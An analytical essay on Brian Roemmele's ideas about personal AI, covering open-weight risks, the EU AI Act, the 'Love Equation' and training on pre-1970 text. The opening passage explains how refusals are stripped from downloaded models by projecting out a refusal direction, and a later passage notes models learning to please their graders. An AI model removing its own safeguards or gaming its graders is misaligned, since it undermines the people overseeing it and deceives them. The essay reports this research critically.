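An owner with some skill can remove the refusals that come with a downloaded model. Arditi and colleagues showed how in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), using 13 open-weight models. A model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, r, that the models relied on to refuse. They then removed that direction from the model's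 internal state, x, wherever it appeared:

x′ = x − (x · r)r / |r|²

The models largely stopped refusing and otherwise worked about as well as before. Sokhansanj (2025) warns that people can now run such models on their own computers, where regulators can't see them.

Roemmele would say the information is on the open web anyway. Hong and colleagues came close to testing this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

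That supports Roemmele, though not very firmly. The percentages amount to about four people versus five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Across individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old.

The evidence on cyberattacks is worse for Roemmele's case. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not fundamentally new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

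Both findings make sense if AI gives attackers cheap labour more than secret knowledge. An attack that costs c and works with probability p is profitable when the attacker can take more than c / p from the victim. If one attempt in a hundred works, cutting the cost of each attempt from $20 to 20 cents lowers that amount from $2,000 to $20. People who used to have too little money to be worth robbing become targets, even though the techniques were always on the web.

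Neither finding isolates the effect of open release. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones, and the resold accounts show that people can get around access limits on closed models too. A company can still cancel an account or weaken the closed model it sells, while the developer of an open-weight model can't recall it. Anthropic and OpenAI have limited, or planned to limit, the hacking abilities of their public models, according to Law Gazette's *US government’s clashes with AI pioneers over national security*.

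But defenders get the same tools. Law Gazette also notes that GLM-5.2, an open model from China, can match US models at finding security bugs, and the person who finds a bug may want to fix it. I think open release probably increases some kinds of cybercrime, but nobody has measured by how much. Investigators could find out by recording which model the attackers used in each case. If attacks jumped soon after a strong open release but not after a similar closed one, that would be good evidence of added harm. For biology, researchers would need to repeat the trial using current open models with their refusals removed.

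### Do safety rules protect the big companies?

People can oppose an AI regulation without dismissing the danger it addresses. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued against banning superintelligence in a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Yet Ball, who called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist", told 80,000 Hours that even he had concerns about the future.

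In the 2023 interviews, Roemmele said that regulators don't know better than anyone else, but he didn't argue that safety rules help large companies. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made that argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). If rules restrict access to powerful models, he wrote, only groups rich enough to train them or ruthless enough to steal them will have them, and those groups could become more powerful than any state. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* took the opposing view later that year, arguing that not every safety rule is "regulatory capture" (regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control) and that even some challengers to the big companies wanted the government to step in.

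The table lists the main duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. The Act treats the most capable models as a "systemic risk".

| Who | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Risk testing, security and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone running a downloaded model for personal use | No | No | No |
| Developer of an open-source model without systemic risk | No | Yes | No |
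| Developer of a closed model without systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer of any model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 falls below that threshold, even though training it on one gaming card would take about 900 years, so no hobbyist will cross it by accident. An opinion piece in The European Conservative objects that the European Commission can also decide on its own to place a model in this class, even an open-source one. The Commission does have that power, and it makes planning harder for small developers.

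Vague wording also favors large companies, which can pay lawyers to interpret it. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain and depends on one definition. If compliance cost €2 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue from a company that brings in €20 billion and 10% from one that brings in €20 million.

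The Act therefore puts little burden on people who run their own AI, and it gives small open-source developers some relief. It probably does the most harm to small companies that release very large open-weight models. This matters because Roemmele's plan depends on such releases continuing. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, addresses this problem more directly by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

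Roemmele found it insulting that ChatGPT kept reminding him it was a language model, and he suspected that regulators had scared OpenAI into it. The Act accommodates this complaint. It requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, except when that is already obvious.

The effects of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, give Howard's argument some support. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors, and concentration among those vendors rose by 17%. Google gained share. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, so the AI Act's thresholds may prevent a similar result.

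Rules for developers can still affect owners indirectly. In its 2024 licence for Llama 3.2, Meta barred people living in the EU from using the versions that could read images, while the company was complaining about unpredictable European regulation.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect on competition. Over the next few years, researchers could compare how many small companies release models above the 10²⁵-operation line in Europe and elsewhere, and what compliance costs them. If many open developers begin keeping their models just below that line, that would be an early sign that Howard was right.

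## The Love Equation and training on older sources

Roemmele objects to most restrictions on what a finished model may say, but he cares a lot about how people train it. In late 2025 he proposed two ways to give a model a good character from the start: a formula he calls the Love Equation, and training on older printed text.

Roemmele's own wording is available mostly second-hand. The quotations from him below come from *Modes, Recognition, and Autonomy* (2026), a sympathetic paper that Leon Kuunders wrote with several chatbots as co-authors. It quotes the December 2025 article in which Roemmele set out the equation.

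### The equation

Roemmele traces the idea to a night in 1978, when he lay under the stars and wondered what a benevolent alien intelligence would be like. He decided that any intelligence that lasts long enough to become advanced must have solved the problem of cooperation. Decades later he wrote this as

dE/dt = β(C − D)E

The left side is the rate at which E changes over time. People who use the equation differ slightly on what the other symbols mean. The table compares Kuunders's reading with the one in *Our Principles*, a page from LEQ Dynamics, a company that sells AI agents and credits Roemmele with the formula.

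| Symbol | Kuunders | LEQ Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| E | Emotional complexity, or capacity for love and empathy | Level of genuine empathy, care and love in the system |
| C | Cooperation | Average reward gained from cooperation |
| D | Defection | Average reward gained from cheating, betrayal and exploitation |
| β | Selection strength | How strongly the system rewards cooperative behaviour |

If β, C and D stay constant, dividing both sides by E and integrating gives

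E(t) = E₀ × exp(β(C − D)t)

where E₀ is the starting value. E grows exponentially when C is larger than D and shrinks exponentially when D is larger. With β = 0.5, C = 0.8 and D = 0.3, the rate is 0.25, so E doubles every ln 2 / 0.25 ≈ 2.8 units of time. If C and D swap values, E halves in the same time.

The mathematics is correct, but it describes any quantity that grows in proportion to itself, including money in a savings account. As a model of love, it has some odd consequences. If E starts at zero it stays at zero, so a system with no empathy could cooperate forever without gaining any. E also depends on the whole history of C − D, so it can stay high long after a betrayal begins. Suppose an AI cooperates at the rate above for 20 units of time, then exploits everyone for 10. E grows 148-fold during the cooperation and is still 12 times its starting value when the exploitation ends,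 so anyone relying on E would think the system was very loving.

The equation also models the wrong direction of influence for safety. Cooperation raises E, but E has no effect on C or D. A developer wants to know whether a caring system will keep cooperating once it could get away with defecting, which would require a second equation for how E affects C and D.

### Why should cooperation win?

Roemmele's argument that love is necessary for survival relies on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations among so many habitable worlds. He argues that civilizations built on exploitation destroy themselves before they reach the stars, and he counts the silence as evidence because "we observe no galaxy-spanning defectors". But nobody has observed galaxy-spanning cooperators either. If love lets civilizations survive and spread, some of them should be visible,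 so the silence weakens that claim about as much as it supports the claim that exploitative civilizations destroy themselves.

Kuunders offers better support from game theory, where cooperative strategies can do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and someone who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and that after every round there is a probability δ of another one. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Betraying the other player now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

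3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

So cooperation benefits partners who will probably meet again and can punish each other. The AI-doom argument is about a system so capable that it no longer needs people and they can't punish it. Game theory gives no reason to expect cooperation in that case, and in a single round with these payoffs, defection always gives the defector a better result.

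### Who measures C and D?

Kuunders concedes that nobody has defined β, C or D precisely enough to measure them. Measuring them would also require deciding how much each person affected by the AI counts. For example, a personal AI that helps its owner hide a damp wall from someone buying the house cooperates with the owner and defects against the buyer, but the formula has only one C and one D.

Roemmele's biological account of love doesn't settle this. He describes love as a system centred on the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, which evolved to bind individuals into larger cooperative groups. But binding people into a group can make them treat outsiders worse. De Dreu and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011) that men who inhaled oxytocin favoured their own group more, although later studies of the hormone have had mixed results.

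Supporters of the equation already disagree about what counts as defection. Kuunders includes constitutional AI and training from human feedback, because they restrict the AI's autonomy. A developer could just as easily count them as cooperation with the public. LEQ Dynamics wants its agents to take an action only if it increases C − D, and it regards flattery as disguised defection.

An appeal to love may produce flattery. Kuunders's chatbot co-authors first criticised Roemmele's article, objecting that nobody could verify his training claims and that the mathematics was too general to support his conclusions. Kuunders then asked how they would choose their words if they truly loved. They replied that they had been evaluating when they should have been "recognizing", and wrote a rebuttal of their own critique, although nobody had answered any of their original objections. Many of the doubts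 remain in the finished paper.

The paper also reports an experiment in support of the equation. Two versions of Claude, communicating through a shared list of words, both settled on "here_we_are" and "love". Kuunders puts the chance of this at less than 0.01%, but that figure assumes the models chose at random. Both models came from the same company and had seen the project's material on love and recognition, which made these words likely choices.

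### From a formula to training

According to Kuunders, Roemmele says he has trained models with the equation guiding the loss function, the number that training minimizes. He also says that "rogue teams" at AI companies have replicated the work. Kuunders found no documentation for either claim, and Roemmele doesn't name the teams.

The equation can't guide training until someone supplies values for C and D. The simplest method would be to have a grader score each reply for cooperation, c, and defection, d, and then train the model to raise the total of c − d. That would be ordinary reinforcement learning, with the usual risk that the model learns to please the grader, as later versions of o3 tended to do.

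Keeping the exponential would make things worse, because training for the highest average E can favour risky policies. Suppose one policy has an equal chance of bringing the exponent, β(C − D)t, to +5 or −5. E is then multiplied by 148 or by 0.007, for an average of 74. A policy that reliably reaches +4 multiplies E by only 55. Training would favour the first policy, even though it wipes out nearly all the empathy half the time.

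### Other attempts to make AI care

Other people also want AI that cares about humans, and most of them admit they don't know how to build it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, argued in August 2025 that AI needs something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He also said he didn't know how to give AI such instincts technically.

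*What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar position. Its author finds hope in parents' ability to love their children more than themselves, but has "no solution" for reproducing this in a machine and suspects it needs a new kind of architecture. Even then, the AI would have billions of "children" whose interests conflict. Roemmele's equation has no term for such conflicts, which also arise in the house-buyer problem.

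The AI researcher Joel Lehman, who discussed on Clearer Thinking whether machines can love and care, offers a more modest version of this idea. In *Machine Love* (2023), he proposed that a machine could show love by supporting people's growth on their own terms, whether or not it feels anything. He tried this with language models but called the experiments proofs of concept, and he acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of human flourishing to aim for.

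Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, has examined the mechanism in the most detail. In late 2025 he described a "sympathy reward", in which it feels good when someone we like is happy and bad when they suffer. He explains that it can fail because people can escape the bad feeling without helping, either by not thinking about the sufferer or by coming to see them as less than human. An AI with the same drive might do the same. Byrnes's account is much more useful to a developer than the Love Equation because it identifies particular failures to test for.

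### The case for high-protein data

Roemmele prefers training text from 1870 to 1970, when, he says, "every word carried accountability and optimism outweighed cynicism". A sensible argument supports this preference. Printing cost money, so publishers had a reason to be choosy. Editors cut and corrected, and the name on the cover told readers who was responsible. Website comments, by contrast, are free to post and often anonymous. Archives also hold trade journals, manuals and letters that aren't online, which could teach a model things it can't learn from the web.

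Many people agree that books make good training data. Dan Cohen, a historian and university librarian, calls library collections humanity's most "editorially refined" record of knowledge and wants academic researchers to have better access to them. Old books have also become attractive because no AI wrote any of them. Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (July 2026) quotes a 404 Media report on ISBNdb, a firm that buys books in bulk for AI companies and advertises them as "dense, edited, authoritative". The programmer Simon Willison highlighted another 404 Media investigation, which followed a shipment of rare books to an Amazon AI training site. The big companies Roemmele distrusts are already collecting his high-protein data, and they can afford much more of it than he can.

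High printing costs filter out text that nobody will pay to publish, but many people have paid to publish lies. The *Dearborn Independent* had editors, a large printing bill and a nationally famous owner, Henry Ford, and from 1920 to 1922 it ran a long series of antisemitic conspiracy theories.

### How much old text is there, and how good is it?

The largest well-documented release is *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), which contains 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, or about 242 billion tokens. Harvard's project has also worked with the Boston Public Library to scan millions of old newspaper articles. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. At that ratio, Harvard's books could be used to train a model with about 12 billion parameters, which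 would need about 6 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and run easily on a good home computer.

That is encouraging for Roemmele, but fewer than half the volumes are in English, and many are from before 1870. Developers also now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 times as many as the Harvard collection contains.

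Scanning adds errors. If software reads each character correctly 99% of the time, it gets about one in twenty five-letter words wrong (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Faded newsprint in narrow columns is usually harder to read than a book.

Older sources can also be misdated, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, an article about Talkie, a model trained on historical text. Catalogue records can be wrong, and a later edition may include an introduction or corrections written decades afterwards. Talkie's outputs sometimes seem to reflect events after its cutoff. Its public demo also has moderation and warnings for problematic outputs, so training on old text did not let its makers avoid the kind of restrictions that Roemmele dislikes in modern chatbots.

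A model trained only on text published up to 1970 would describe homosexuality as a mental disorder, since American psychiatrists didn't remove it from their manual until 1973. It would have no information about personal computers. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models and found that they did worse on tests from a different period than their training text. Further training on newer examples didn't fully fix this. An owner could have the model search current documents, as Roemmele's device would, but it would still evaluate modern medicine using the assumptions of 1970.

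*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg et al., 2018) measured prejudice in older texts by turning words from each decade into vectors and checking which adjectives lay closest to Asian surnames, compared with white ones. For the 1910s, these included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". The associations weakened over the century, especially after the 1960s, when Roemmele's preferred period ends. Ranke-4B, a set of historical models from a group including researchers at the University of Zurich, was trained from scratch on text up to dates between 1913 and 1946. Its developers warn that the models reproduce the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of their sources, which is useful to historians but would be much less welcome in a personal assistant.

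As Harvard Magazine points out, training on public-domain works avoids the copyright lawsuits that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta face. In the United States, everything published before 1931 is in the public domain, which covers about 60% of Roemmele's century. Many books from 1931 to 1963 are also in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but someone has to check each one. Books from 1970 stay protected until the end of 2065. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could legally buy printed books, scan them and train on them, so a developer with enough money can also use books still under copyright, unless a higher court rules otherwise.

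### The Empirical Distrust term

Roemmele also proposed a way to train models to prefer old sources. His Empirical Distrust term is meant to reduce a model's reliance on highly authoritative sources that nobody can check. Kuunders thought the description too vague to reproduce, but programmers have turned it into code. One project's *Complete Training Guide* explains how to run it on a Mac.

Before training starts, the software gives each document an authority score, w, between 0 and 1, and a "provenance entropy", H, which is supposed to measure how many independent sources support it. The distrust term is then

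L = α[ln(1 − w) + H]², with α = 2.7

The table applies this formula to the scores that the guide assigns to some of its sources.

| Source | Authority, w | Entropy, H | Distrust term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents before 1970 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 130 |
| Historical newspapers | 0.15 | 6.0 | 92 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.50 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| News summaries | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

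The guide adds this number to the ordinary loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. To decide how to change the model's parameters, θ, training calculates how the total loss varies with them:

∇(ordinary loss + L) = ∇(ordinary loss) + 0

The last part is zero because L depends only on the document's scores, which the model's parameters don't affect. The model therefore learns exactly what it would have without the term. In the guide's sample test, the ordinary loss is 10.4567 and the distrust loss is 32.4521, so about three quarters of the total is a constant that training can't reduce.

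The guide recommends that 35–40% of the training text be modern, high-authority material, included "for contrast". Because the distrust term does nothing, the model learns to imitate that material along with the rest.

Multiplying the two numbers would fix the main problem. A patent would then count about 28 times as much as a Wikipedia article, although a developer could get much the same result by showing the model each patent more often. The ranking would still be strange, because Wikipedia would get about 130 times the weight of news summaries. The guide gives the summaries less authority and more entropy than Wikipedia, and both differences should make them more trusted. They get so little weight because the two parts of the formula nearly cancel for them, and squaring shrinks the small remainder further.

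The deeper problem is that the scores don't measure whether a document is true. Publication before 1970 lowers a document's authority score, while phrases like "experts agree" and mentions of the World Health Organization raise it. An entropy of 7 bits corresponds to 128 equally important independent sources, but a patent is one document, written for someone who wants to own an invention. In 1912 an American patented the Revigator, a crock lined with radioactive ore that people used to make their drinking water radioactive. The guide's scores would make its patent one of the most trusted documents in the collection.

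### Does early training data shape behaviour?

Both proposals assume that what a model learns from the start matters more than later correction, and recent experiments give this idea some good support. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. As many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material failed to teach it to the models, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. An owner can remove the refusals from a downloaded model fairly easily, so leaving material out of the training data is a much sturdier protection. It isn't complete, because the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

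But leaving out the bad material conflicts with Roemmele's remark to Future Commerce in 2023 that a model needs examples of bad to recognise good. Li and colleagues tested almost exactly this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Without further intervention, models trained on more 4chan were more toxic. They also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which the researchers could find and suppress while the models were writing. With this suppression, the models trained on about 10% 4chan were the least toxic.

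The evidence for Roemmele's 2023 position is therefore better than a strict reading of his later proposal would suggest. Old print contains plenty of bad material, often unmarked in respectable books. Li and colleagues needed labelled examples of toxic text before they could suppress anything. A developer using high-protein data would also need people to label the prejudices of 1910 by modern standards.

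*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the subject of the text may matter more than its age. The researchers trained models on extra documents in which AI systems behave well or badly, then tested them on situations with an aligned and a misaligned choice. Documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and some of the benefit survived later training. Those about badly behaved AI made the models' choices somewhat worse. Training only on print from 1870 to 1970 would exclude nearly everything people have written about AI, but could still include Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity. Anyone who trains a model on Roemmele's plan should probably add some newer stories about well-behaved AI.
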